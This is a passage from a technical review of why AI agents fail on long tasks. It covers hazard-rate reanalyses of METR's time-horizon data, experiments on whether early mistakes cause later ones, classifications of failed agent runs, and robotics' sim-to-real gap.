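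A constant hazard rate also implies that every minute of human work is equally risky, which is doubtful. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's results for 26 AI systems using a curve that could bend anywhere to fit the data. They found that difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then rose steadily for longer tasks. Raising an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

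### Hamilton's reanalysis and Ord's retraction

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which survival analysts use when the hazard rate may change over time. It adds one number, the shape *k*, to Ord's formula:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^{k}}.$$

When *k* is 1, the hazard rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If *k* is above 1, the hazard rises as the task goes on, as it does for a machine part that wears out. If *k* is below 1, the hazard falls, so the longer an agent has survived, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

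Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. More capable models failed less often overall, but their *k* hardly changed. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this and withdrew the earlier hypothesis, writing that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". Ord changed position because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone was not enough, because a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well.

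The choice of curve makes a large practical difference. These are the formulas' results for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour:

| Curve | Success on a 15-minute task | Success on a 4-hour task | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate (*k* = 1) | 84% | 6% | 19 minutes | 52 seconds |
| METR's curve with *β* = 1 | 80% | 20% | 15 minutes | 36 seconds |
| Weibull with *k* = 0.6, typical of AI | 74% | 20% | 9 minutes | 3 seconds |
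| Weibull with *k* = 0.37, as for humans | 66% | 31% | 3 minutes | 0.04 seconds |

A lower *k* means a higher success rate on tasks longer than an hour and a lower one on shorter tasks. METR's curve and the Weibull with *k* = 0.6 give the same success rate at four hours, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 12. For curves fitted to real data, Ord puts the gap at a factor of 20. The human horizon of 0.04 seconds is absurd as a task length, which shows how unreliable such extrapolations are.

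The data are not enough to determine which curve is right. Hamilton found that METR's curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord still leaned towards the Weibull, which he thought more plausible before considering the data. METR's note on modelling choices reported that the two curves did about equally well on families of tasks left out of the fitting.

In its note on limits, METR estimates that directly measuring a 99% horizon, the length of task an agent can complete 99 times in 100, would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would come out as zero. These requirements are so hard to meet that nobody has a good estimate of the 99% horizon for today's agents, which is the figure many employers would most want.

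### Why a mixture of tasks looks like a falling hazard

Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that none of these curves can show whether the risk of failure falls during a task. METR's scores record only whether an agent completed each task, and each task has one length. The curve therefore compares short tasks with different, longer tasks, which may also differ in how hard they are per minute.

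A made-up example shows how this can mislead. Suppose that at every length, half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The hazard rate is constant within each task, with a half-life of four hours for easy tasks and 15 minutes for hard ones. On one-hour tasks, the agent succeeds at 84% of the easy ones and 6% of the hard ones, for an average of 45%. The average falls to 36% on two-hour tasks, 30% on three-hour tasks and 25% on four-hour tasks.

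The agent has almost no successes on hard tasks at the longer lengths, so the averages there reflect the easy ones. For this reason alone, the failure rate seems to fall steeply if these averages are read as the progress of a single task, from 55% of runs in the first hour to 21% of the survivors in the second and 16% of those still going in the fourth.

Statisticians have long known about this effect in medicine. *How to interpret hazard ratios* (2026) illustrates it with an imaginary population in which half the people carry an undiscovered genetic risk factor. Each person's risk of dying stays constant, but the group's death rate falls over time as high-risk people die and low-risk people make up a growing share of the survivors.

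Ord had raised the same possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper, and Zhao gave an exact condition for it. A METR curve could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard rate if its *β* is 1 or less, which is the case when its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. In METR's newer data, the best estimate of *β* is 1 or less for 19 of the 20 models that Zhao analysed.

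If tasks differ in difficulty but share the same *k*, a Weibull fit of 0.6 shows only that the *k* within each task is at least 0.6. A *k* of 0.6, 1 or 2 could produce the same curve. Zhao simulated tasks that had a constant hazard rate (*k* = 1) but differed in difficulty, and the Weibull fit gave 0.53. Hamilton's results are therefore compatible with Ord's original hypothesis, and Ord may have given it up too soon.

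### What a second run adds

Running each task several times helps to compare agents, because two agents with the same average pass rate can have different pass^k scores (the chance that all k runs of a task succeed). The scores depend on how much the tasks vary in difficulty for each agent. The more they vary, the more often runs of the same task have the same result.

In METR's data, 83% of the pairings of an AI system with a task had the same result on every run, according to a count by Nguyen and Fithian that Zhao cites. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

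Zhao turned this idea into a way of estimating *k*. Give each task its own difficulty *Z*, which multiplies its hazard. The chance that one run succeeds is then

$$e^{-Z(t/s)^k},$$

where *s* sets the time scale. The chance that two independent runs both succeed is the square of this, which doubles the exponent. Lengthening the task by a factor of 2^(1/k) doubles the exponent too, so

$$\text{pass}^2(t) = \text{pass}^1\!\left(2^{1/k}\,t\right).$$

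With a constant hazard rate, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task, because they expose the agent to the same total risk. The matching single task is 85 minutes long if *k* is 2 and more than three hours long if *k* is 0.6. A researcher can plot the success rate for one run and for two runs in a row against task length, and work out *k* from the distance between the curves.

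This works only if the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Interpreting *k* as the way risk changes during a task also requires assuming that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. It could easily be false, since a longer programming job may involve a larger codebase from the start. Researchers usually can't detect this from results recorded only at the end of each task. If success falls with length, a model in which early steps are equally hard in short and long tasks will fit the results as well as one in which they are not.

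### Testing whether longer tasks are harder from the start

To test the assumption, Zhao needed tasks of different lengths that began with the same steps. Each task starts with a single digit and two lists of numbers. At each step, the model multiplies the current value by the next number in one list and adds the next number from the other. For instance, if the current value is 3, multiplying by 2 and adding 1 gives 7. The task is designed to keep the correct value between 0 and 9, and the first 24 steps of a 48-step task are the same as the 24-step task.

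Zhao preregistered the experiments, writing down the predictions and the planned analysis before collecting the data. In the first, Qwen3-8B, this time allowed to reason before answering, attempted 100 of these tasks eight times at each length. When the task ended at step 24, 697 of the 800 runs got all of the first 24 steps right. When it continued to step 48, only 573 got those same 24 steps right. The longer version did worse on the shared steps in 65 of the 100 tasks, better in 17 and equally well in 18.

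Three more experiments on new sets of tasks gave the same overall result. One tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on tasks of 48 and 96 steps. The model's success on the first 48 steps was about 32 percentage points lower in the 96-step version.

At least for Qwen3-8B under its recommended settings, most of the extra failures came near the end of the 24 steps that the short and long tasks shared. Lengthening the task from 24 to 48 steps made no difference to the first 6 steps and lowered success over the first 18 by only 2 percentage points. On steps 19 to 24, the model failed 1.8% of the time in the short task and 13.4% of the time in the long one.

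A longer task has longer lists to read and requires more steps. To separate the two effects, Zhao gave the model the long lists but added a sentence telling it to output only the first 24 values. For Qwen3-8B, success fell by 9.5 points overall. The longer lists, which added only 144 tokens to the input, lowered it by 11.5 points. Asking for more steps lowered it by 1.3 points, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and the added sentence seemed to help slightly.

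For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half the drop, and asking for more steps also had a clear effect. Qwen3-8B wrote about 40% more text before answering when the lists were longer, so it may have had trouble finding the right entry, made a mistake in its longer working, or both.

The experiments also showed directly how risk changes within a run. If the hazard rate were constant, the chance of getting 48 steps right would be the square of the chance of getting 24 right. In the first experiment, the actual figure was about 50 percentage points lower, so for at least some of the tasks the second half was much riskier than the first. This comparison uses two points in the same runs, so it doesn't depend on any assumption about shorter tasks.

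These are small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the results are weak evidence of how often the assumption fails in agents' everyday work, but they do show that it can fail badly. A model that handles a step almost perfectly in a short task can be several times more likely to get the same step wrong in a longer one.

### METR's data reanalysed

Zhao also applied the repeated-run method to METR's two public data releases, which cover 170 and 228 tasks. The analysis assumes that METR's curve has the right form, that runs of the same task are independent, that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length, and that the number of times METR ran a task did not depend on the results. None of these assumptions can be confirmed from the data. Reading the results as changes in risk during a task also requires the prefix assumption.

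None of the main analyses gave clear evidence that the hazard falls during tasks. For the most capable models, those with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, the estimates indicated a rising hazard for all five in the older release and nine out of ten in the newer one.

The result for the newer release is fragile. It disappeared for all ten models when Zhao excluded tasks with estimated times and used only those that METR had timed with real people. Runs launched together might also share a technical fault, which would make their outcomes match more often and bias the estimate towards a rising hazard. To check this, Zhao repeated the analysis with pairs of runs from different batches. The result held for all five models in the older release but for only three of the five that could be tested in the newer one.

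Even where the estimate holds up, it has two possible explanations. Agents may become more likely to fail as a task goes on, for instance because their mistakes accumulate. Or longer tasks may be harder from the first step, as they were in the arithmetic experiments. Telling these apart would require a benchmark with long tasks that begin with the same steps as shorter ones, and a record of whether each run was still correct where the shorter task ends.

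## Where do long runs go wrong, and do early mistakes cause later ones?

An agent that fails a long job may have made several mistakes. The first may have caused the others, or the job may have been hard enough that the agent would have made them anyway. The difference affects what is worth fixing, because catching the first mistake prevents the later ones only if it caused them.

One mistake can cause another in two ways. It can change the situation, for instance by leaving the agent on the wrong web page, where the planned next click no longer works. It can also stay in the text that the model reads and make further mistakes more likely, even if nothing else has changed.

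### How a slip leads to unfamiliar situations

Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed the first route in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Imitation learning trains a program to copy what an expert did in the situations the expert met. A program that learns to drive from a skilled driver mostly sees views from the middle of the lane. If it drifts towards the kerb, it sees a view its training never covered, so it may steer badly and drift further.

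Suppose the learner departs from the expert's choice in a share *ε* of the situations the expert meets, and each step costs between 0 (perfect) and 1 (as bad as possible). Over a task of *T* steps, Ross and Bagnell proved that

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

where *J* is the expected total cost. The chance that the learner has slipped by step *t* is at most *tε*. After a slip its training guarantees nothing, so in the worst case it pays the full cost at every remaining step. Adding up these chances over all *T* steps gives a total that grows with the square of the task's length.

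A learner that slips on 0.1% of steps and never gets back on course would spend, on average, about 5 steps off course in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task. Doubling the task's length would almost quadruple the number of steps off course. If the learner always recovered within five steps, it would average at most about half a step off course in the shorter task and one step in the longer task, and the number would only double.

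Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) showed how to teach that kind of recovery. They let the learner act, asked the expert what to do in the situations it reached, added the answers to the training data and repeated this. The extra cost is then roughly *uTε*, where *ε* is now the error rate in the learner's own situations and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can always recover in five steps, *u* is about 5 however long the task is, and the cost grows in proportion to the task's length. If nobody can undo the mistake, *u* is as large as the rest of the task, and the cost again grows with the square of the length.

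*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) found that plain copying can do better than the old bound suggests when the expert is consistent and the learner can represent the expert's rule exactly. The learner trains with logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models, which penalises it for giving a low probability to the expert's choice. For a given number of demonstrations, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's then grows only in proportion to length. Roughly speaking, a longer demonstration also contains more examples, so *ε* falls as *T* rises and cancels one of the two *T*s. The original bound still holds, but it treats *ε* as fixed.

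The problem is worse for machines that choose from a continuous range, such as a steering angle or the force in a robot's joint, because a learner can never match the expert exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes control problems in which a learner's error grows exponentially with the length of the task, which can happen even when the physical system damps small disturbances. The result applies to learners that see only the expert's demonstrations and respond smoothly and predictably to the current state. Committing to several actions at a time can avoid the problem, as can demonstrations that cover a wider range of situations.

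These theorems are only a rough guide to language-model agents, because companies also train these agents on the agents' own attempts, including their mistakes. But the theorems still suggest that an error rate measured on clean runs will underestimate the error rate after something has gone wrong, which can be tested.

### Mistakes in the model's own text

Sinha and colleagues tested this idea with their running-total task, in which accuracy per turn fell during the run. The fall could have come from the growing length of the text the model had to read, or from the model's own mistakes building up in that text. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, warns that researchers often confuse the number of steps in a task with the amount of text a model can read at once. An agent can take many steps while reading little text at a time if its harness keeps shortening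 the history.

To separate the two causes, the researchers made up histories of earlier turns in the model's own format, with a chosen share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If the history is entirely correct, any drop in accuracy since the first turn must come from the length of the text. The length and the task stay the same as the share of wrong answers rises, so any further drop must come from the mistakes.

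The scoring did not penalise a model for inheriting a wrong total. Suppose the true total is 43, the false history gives 50, and the next word is worth 12. The correct reply is then 62, and any other reply is a new mistake.

Both causes were real. With an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, and it dropped further as the researchers planted more errors in the history. Larger models overcame only the first problem. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history but still got worse as the share of errors rose. A plausible explanation is that language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which after many wrong sums is another wrong sum, and that larger models are better at picking up such patterns.

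Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on. These models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when none was. This may be because their training rewarded correct answers rather than likely ones. It may also be because the harness deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. Asking ordinary models to write out their steps did not remove the effect.

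Hiding older turns, including the model's own replies, also helped Gemma3 12B keep going for longer. That fits self-conditioning, although a shorter history also means less text to read. Hiding turns worked because the model needed only the latest total to continue, which is rarely true of an office job.

The planted histories are direct evidence that earlier errors can cause later ones, at least in models that answer without reasoning. Most current agents reason before they act, so this effect may have largely disappeared in them. Sinha and colleagues also looked for a similar pattern, in which agents repeat earlier mistakes until they fail, in failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimated that it appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require tools and web searches), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores described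 in text). These counts don't show whether an agent repeats a mistake because it has read the first one or because the same weakness produces it every time.

### Do long tasks fail more often than the arithmetic predicts?

If early mistakes make later ones more likely, one might expect success on long tasks to fall faster than *p^n*, the formula for independent steps. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, looked for this in 23,392 runs by ten openly available models. They used 396 tasks, divided equally among three kinds of work and four lengths. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses. These are the averages for the simpler harness, with partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1:

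| Time a person needs | Pass rate | Partial credit, software | Partial credit, web research | Partial credit, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Scores halved for software work but hardly changed for documents. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 actions from an agent, whereas a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. The number of actions therefore seems to matter more than the time a person would take, as one would expect if small failures add up.

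To compare their results with *p^n*, Khanal and colleagues treated a task in the second band as two short tasks and one in the third band as four. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts 33.0% in the third band (0.758⁴), but the model passed only 22.2%. Mistral Nemo passed 12.1% in the second band, where the formula predicts 28.6%. The researchers conclude from these two cases and the average decline that, for most models, reliability falls faster than the formula predicts.

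The same calculation for all ten models does not support this. Six models fall below the prediction in the second band, one of them barely, but only two do in the third. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model passed 62.6% of tasks in the third band, more than twice the predicted 29.5%.

A pass rate below *p^n* also wouldn't show that early mistakes cause later ones. If any mistake ruins a task, the agent passes only if it makes none, so mistakes after the first don't affect the pass rate. For a given overall error rate, mistakes that cluster in the same runs leave more runs without any mistakes. Clustering can lower the pass rate only when the agent could have survived one mistake but not several.

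Another of the paper's findings suggests that long tasks are harder from the start. GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing the first part of the job in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 2% and 11%. Mistakes in earlier parts of a job cannot explain a failure in the first part, although Khanal and colleagues read this finding as a sign that errors persist. In Zhao's arithmetic experiments, models also did worse on the same opening steps when the task was longer.

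### Incoherent tool use and unhelpful notes

Khanal and colleagues also tried to detect "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making coherent progress. Their detector examines the last five tool calls and measures how varied they are, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where *p_i* is the share of calls that went to tool *i*. Five calls to the same tool give 0 bits, and calls to five different tools give 2.32. The detector reports a meltdown when the figure climbs above 1.711 bits.

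DeepSeek-V3 had meltdowns in 19% of its runs on the longest tasks and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, while seven of the ten models had none. Those two models also earned the most partial credit on these tasks. The paper attributes this to strong models attempting ambitious strategies and sometimes losing control of them.

The detector's design suggests a simpler explanation. With five calls, the entropy can exceed 1.711 bits only if the agent has used at least four different tools. The detector would flag an agent that lists a folder, reads a file, searches the web and runs a program, even though that agent may be working sensibly. It would miss an agent that keeps repeating one failed call, because the entropy would be zero. These rates are therefore poor evidence of how often agents collapse.

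The second harness let the agent save notes, which then appeared in its instructions at every turn. No model earned more partial credit with it on tasks of 30 minutes or longer. Scores for six of the ten models changed by 0.03 or less, while Kimi K2.5 lost 0.14 and Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model lost 0.13. Saving a note used up one of a limited number of steps, and every note added to the text the model had to read from then on. The experiment tested only this simple kind of memory, in which old notes never expire.

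### What researchers find in failed runs

Pass rates do not show what went wrong, so several groups have read through failed runs and sorted the failures into kinds. For this purpose, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built HORIZON, a set of tasks described in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. They lengthened short tasks by adding steps or joining several tasks. For websites and operating systems, they started only with tasks that GPT-5-mini had always solved in a baseline run, so a model that failed the longer version could at least do the original task.

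In simulated robot tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and finally 7% as the tasks got longer. Independent failures on each subtask cannot easily explain this drop, since even ten independent subtasks with a 93% success rate would all succeed nearly half the time. Joining tasks can create difficulties that neither task had alone. In one run, the robot picked up a cube and then tried to grasp a second with the same hand, without putting down the first.

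An AI judge read 3,132 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 and sorted the 1,995 failures into seven categories, although one chart's caption names older models. Planning errors were the largest category in every domain, making up 95% of failures in robot tasks, 79% in databases, 75% on websites and 37% in operating systems. In operating systems, misread instructions (26%), trouble with the environment (17%) and limited memory (15%) were also common.

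This is weaker evidence against friction than it seems, because the category is broader than its name. Besides bad plans, it includes execution failures by agents whose plans were sound, such as a mistyped command or a wrong setting. The robot figure also reflects how the test worked. The agent had to write out every movement before the simulator carried out any of them, so almost any mistake would look like a planning error.

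The mix of failures also differed between the two models. Limited memory accounted for 18% of GPT-5-mini's failures and only 2% of Claude Sonnet 4's, while trouble with the environment accounted for 33% of Claude Sonnet 4's. Wang and colleagues state that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. But they break down failures by task type and model, not by task length, so their figures do not show this shift.

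Stronger models also fail in different ways from weaker ones. The data company Surge AI built a simulated computer-parts retailer and gave agents 150 customer-support tasks there. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, report that GPT-5.2, the best of the models they tested in late 2025, failed about 40% of the tasks. They sorted the failures into five levels: using tools, planning, adapting to surprises, keeping track of the facts, and common sense. Weak models mostly failed at the first two levels and strong models at the last two.

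Some of these failures come simply from small difficulties in the environment. In one task, a customer wanted a graphics card from Vortex Labs, which the shop's database spelled "VortexLabs". Three models searched for the name with a space, found nothing and told the customer that the shop didn't stock the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspect and tried other searches.

Others are failures of judgement. GPT-5 had to find support tickets that belonged under "returns". It read one from a parent who wanted a refund for a child's purchase and had discovered it only when the package arrived. The parent evidently had an item to send back. GPT-5 had all the facts it needed and nothing prevented it from moving the ticket, but it left the ticket where it was.

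Ritchie and colleagues say little about how they assigned failures to levels, and they don't report the share of failures at each level or break them down by task length. The order of the levels may also partly result from the method. An agent that cannot search the database never gets far enough to misjudge a ticket, so a weak model's failures at the lower levels hide any it would have had at the higher ones.

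Using a team of agents introduces further kinds of failure. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. Human annotators read the records of what the agents did and identified 14 kinds of failure. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reports that about 42% of the failures came from the design of the system, such as vague roles or no rule for when to stop. About 37% came from poor communication between agents, and about 21% from checking the work badly or stopping at the wrong time. A vague role is closer to missing information than to friction, since a clearer description might fix it, while poor communication can be either.

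Albayaydh and colleagues compared 27 papers and merged more than 60 named kinds of error into six groups. Four cover using tools, planning, coping with long tasks and working with other agents, and the other two cover safety and flaws in the benchmarks. The comparison doesn't show what share of errors falls into each group, because the papers used different tasks and categories. Some of the merging is debatable. For example, the researchers combined invented tool names with calling tools the wrong number of times, although an agent might do the latter simply because it lost count.

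### The first mistake and the fatal one

A common check on such labels is whether two people who read the same run choose the same category. Cohen's kappa measures this agreement after allowing for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where *p_o* is the share of cases on which they agree and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two people agree on 70% of runs and chance would produce 25%, kappa is 0.60. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

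Cemri and colleagues reached an agreement score of 0.88. For HORIZON, two human experts reached 0.61 on 40 failed runs, and the AI judge reached 0.84 with one human. The judge agreed with a person more closely than two people agreed with each other. It may have learned how that person assigns labels, in which case its labels would be consistent but not necessarily correct.

Forty runs are also too few to test the rarer categories. The build-up of earlier errors, one of HORIZON's seven categories, is the most relevant to whether early mistakes cause later ones, but it accounted for only 0.1% of failures in operating systems and none elsewhere. At that rate, a sample of 40 would probably contain no examples.

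The low figure may partly reflect how the researchers define a cause. Wang and colleagues say that they labelled their short example runs by giving priority to the immediate cause at the turning point, where the run first becomes unrecoverable or enters an endless loop. Their rule checks for environment trouble, misread instructions and invented facts before accumulated errors. If the judge followed similar priorities across all the runs, it would have classified many chains of mistakes by the last mistake in the chain.

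One of their examples shows how hard it is to pick the decisive moment. An agent on a shopping site had to report the total of the latest cancelled order. At step 4 it had the list of orders open but left for the Video Games category without checking, and it did the same at step 10. At step 32 it found the total, $365.42, but decided to visit Video Games once more before reporting it. It reached the 60-step limit without giving the answer.

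The paper marks the final step as the point of failure. The first mistake, at step 4, was harmless because the agent could still have succeeded at step 32. Missing that chance is a better candidate for the fatal mistake, though the agent could have answered later too. It is unclear whether the visit at step 4 caused the later ones. The agent may have imitated its earlier behaviour or had the same bad idea each time.

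The first mistake in a run is often harmless. The agents that Duan and colleagues studied recovered from about half of their errors without help. Labelling the first error in each run as the cause of failure would therefore blame many mistakes the agent had already corrected, but the last error may not show why the agent was in trouble.

### Errors that cause errors, and tasks that produce many

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 over 10,664 runs of artificial tasks. A simulator checked the answers exactly, so no judge was needed. In one task, the agent followed a hidden chain by inspecting each point to find the next. Seven of the nine models always succeeded when the chain had two links. With 16 links, the best model succeeded in 33% of runs.

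In the longer runs, accuracy per step averaged 58% over the first third and 44% over the last third. The first error tended to come about a third of the way through, and the agents rarely recovered from it. This pattern suggests that early errors cause later ones, but the scoring may have counted some single errors many times. In a task that required a series of edits to a short string of text, one wrong edit made every later version wrong, even if the model did the remaining edits correctly. Sinha and colleagues adjusted their scoring for inherited errors, but Mittal does not describe a similar correction.

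Mittal also tested shortening the history, which made matters worse. With the full history, each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36%. With a shortened history, it cut them by half. The opposite happened when Gemma3 no longer had access to its older replies. Shortening a history removes old mistakes, but it can also remove earlier work that the model still needs, so whether shortening helps probably depends on the task.

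About 21% of the runs contained a reply that the software could not read as a valid action, and such replies became more common in longer tasks. This is an interface problem, and explaining it does not require assuming that early errors cause later ones. The study's forecasts for real benchmarks are less useful. They give an average reliability of 61% per step and predict 42% success over eight steps, but a constant 61% per step would give only about 2% (0.61⁸). Averaging over models and tasks of very different reliability might explain the higher figure.

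Differences in difficulty between tasks can also make errors cluster, which can look as if one error led to another. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of error at each step, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Suppose also that errors don't affect later steps. The chance of an error at the second step is still 9.2% after an error at the first and 5.3% otherwise, because a run that starts with an error is more likely to be on a hard task.

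None of the studies of failed runs can rule out this explanation, because none changed the earlier part of a run to see what followed. Sinha and colleagues did this with their false histories, so their result is the best evidence that mistakes themselves do harm, but it covers only mistakes in the text. The theory of imitation and many examples, such as the robot with its hand already full, support the other route, in which a slip changes the situation. But they don't show how much that route adds to the failure rate of today's agents.

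A long history can lower an agent's success rate even when it contains no mistakes. One study covered by Albayaydh and colleagues placed the same web tasks inside a longer record of earlier activity. Success fell from 40–50% to less than 10%, although the text still contained the facts the agents needed. The agents mostly lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops. The tasks were no harder, so any estimate of how much early mistakes harm a long run first has to subtract the effect of its length.

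## What did robots and driverless cars meet outside the simulator?

A robot can do a task almost perfectly in simulation and then fail at it on a real workbench. Roboticists call this loss of performance the sim-to-real gap, and they were studying it long before language-model agents existed. Robots also show how one mistake changes the situation for the next step. If a robot knocks over a cup, for example, it has to continue the task with the cup on its side.

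Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated world and the real one. The performance gap is the difference in how well the same policy does in each, where a policy is the program that turns what the robot senses into movements:

$$G = \left| J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \right|.$$

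Here *π* is the policy and *J* is its expected score. No simulator reproduces the world exactly, so the reality gap never closes completely. The performance gap can still be small if the policy tolerates the differences.

### What simulators leave out

Aljalbout and colleagues list more than a dozen causes of the reality gap and the symptoms each one produces. These are some of the main ones:

| Source | Common simplification | On real hardware | Typical symptom |
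|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Objects touch at points, with simple friction | Surfaces deform, stick and slip | The object slides out of the grasp |
| Motors | Full force arrives at once | Force arrives late, and small commands may do nothing | Movements are jerky or late |
| Battery | Power is constant | Voltage drops under load and with age | The robot pushes less hard than intended |
| Sensors | Errors are random and of constant size | Errors vary with distance, surface, light and movement | The policy fails on readings unlike those in training |
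| Objects | Everything is rigid | Cloth folds and robot arms bend | The robot behaves unpredictably |
| Communication | Messages arrive instantly | Some arrive late or never | The robot slows down or freezes |

Gear teeth never fit together perfectly, so when a motor reverses, it turns slightly before the joint moves. Engineers call this "backlash". It changes as the gears wear, so an accurate measurement of it may be wrong a few months later. The simulator also introduces errors of its own because it calculates movement in small time steps, and the tiny errors in each step add up over a long task.

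Most of these difficulties are friction rather than missing information. A robot that doesn't know a cup's weight is missing information, but its loose gears would still cause trouble after it learned the weight.

### How small errors combine in a grasp

A hypothetical robot has learned in simulation to pick up a cup. Its hand approaches at 20 centimetres a second. The real motors respond 50 milliseconds later than the simulated ones, so the hand is 1 centimetre behind where it should be when the fingers start to close. One finger reaches the cup first and nudges it sideways.

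The robot still gets hold of the cup, but it also has to squeeze hard enough. If each of two fingers presses with force *N*, friction can support a weight of up to

$$F = 2\mu N,$$

where *μ* measures how well the surfaces grip each other. In the simulator, *μ* is 0.5 and each finger presses with 4 newtons, so the grasp can support 4 newtons. The cup weighs about 2.94, which leaves a comfortable margin.

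Suppose the real cup is smoother, with a *μ* of 0.4. The grasp can then support 3.2 newtons, which is still enough. If instead the motors deliver 10% less force than the policy commands, the grasp can support 3.6 newtons, which is also enough. But if both are true, it can support only 2.88 newtons, and the cup slips.

As the cup slips, it tilts, and the fingers may hide it from the camera. The robot is now in a situation its training rarely covered, like the driver in imitation learning theory who has drifted out of the lane. A person would feel the cup move and tighten their grip, but many robot policies rely on cameras and have no sense of touch. *T-Rex* (2026) tested robot hands on 12 tasks that depend on touch, such as dealing cards and screwing in a light bulb, and found that without touch sensing, even a model with extensive training failed at precise adjustments. Simply feeding touch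 readings to an existing model could make it perform worse.

### Correcting the simulator

One response is to measure the real robot and make the simulator match. The influential paper *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (Hwangbo and colleagues, 2019) did this for ANYmal, a four-legged robot with springs in its 12 joints. Nobody had equations that described these joints accurately enough, so the researchers trained a neural network on data from the real motors to predict how they would respond to commands, and put that network inside the simulator. Controllers trained in this simulator worked on the physical robot, which could even get up after a fall.

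Engineers have since extended the idea by matching delays and control rates as well as weights and friction, and by training networks to correct the errors that remain in a simulator's predictions. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend repeatedly testing the policy on the real robot, adjusting the simulator and training again. This works best when the difficulties come from the robot itself, because its owner can measure them, and helps less when they come from an unfamiliar setting such as a stranger's kitchen.

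### Training in many simulated worlds

Another response is to stop looking for one correct simulator. In domain randomisation, the policy trains in many simulated worlds with different settings, and the aim is good average performance across them:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\bigl[J_{\xi}(\pi)\bigr].$$

Here *ξ* is one set of simulator settings, such as friction, lighting and motor delay. The distribution *p* gives the range of settings and how often each occurs, and *J_ξ* is the policy's score under settings *ξ*.

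Tobin, Fong and colleagues applied this to vision in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They covered simulated objects with random, unrealistic textures, hoping that the real world would look like "just another variation". A network trained only on these images could locate real objects to within 1.5 centimetres, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them in clutter.

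Two years later OpenAI used a harder version to train a robot hand. In Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues' *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), software automatically widened the range of simulated worlds during training. Policies with a memory seemed to adapt to the particular hand and cube during an attempt. The hand solved 60% of cubes that needed 15 turns, but only 20% of thoroughly scrambled ones that needed 26. If every turn had been equally likely to fail, the second figure would have been about 41%, though both measured rates come from a small number of attempts.

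A policy that always succeeds in 19 simulated worlds and always fails in a twentieth still averages 95%, but the twentieth may be the one that resembles the customer's house. Randomisation also covers only the kinds of variation someone thought to include.

A more realistic simulator is not always better. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) notes that a policy can learn to exploit a simulator's flaws, for instance by taking shortcuts through gaps too small for a real robot. It cites earlier work by Truong and colleagues suggesting that cruder simulations can produce better navigation in real buildings.

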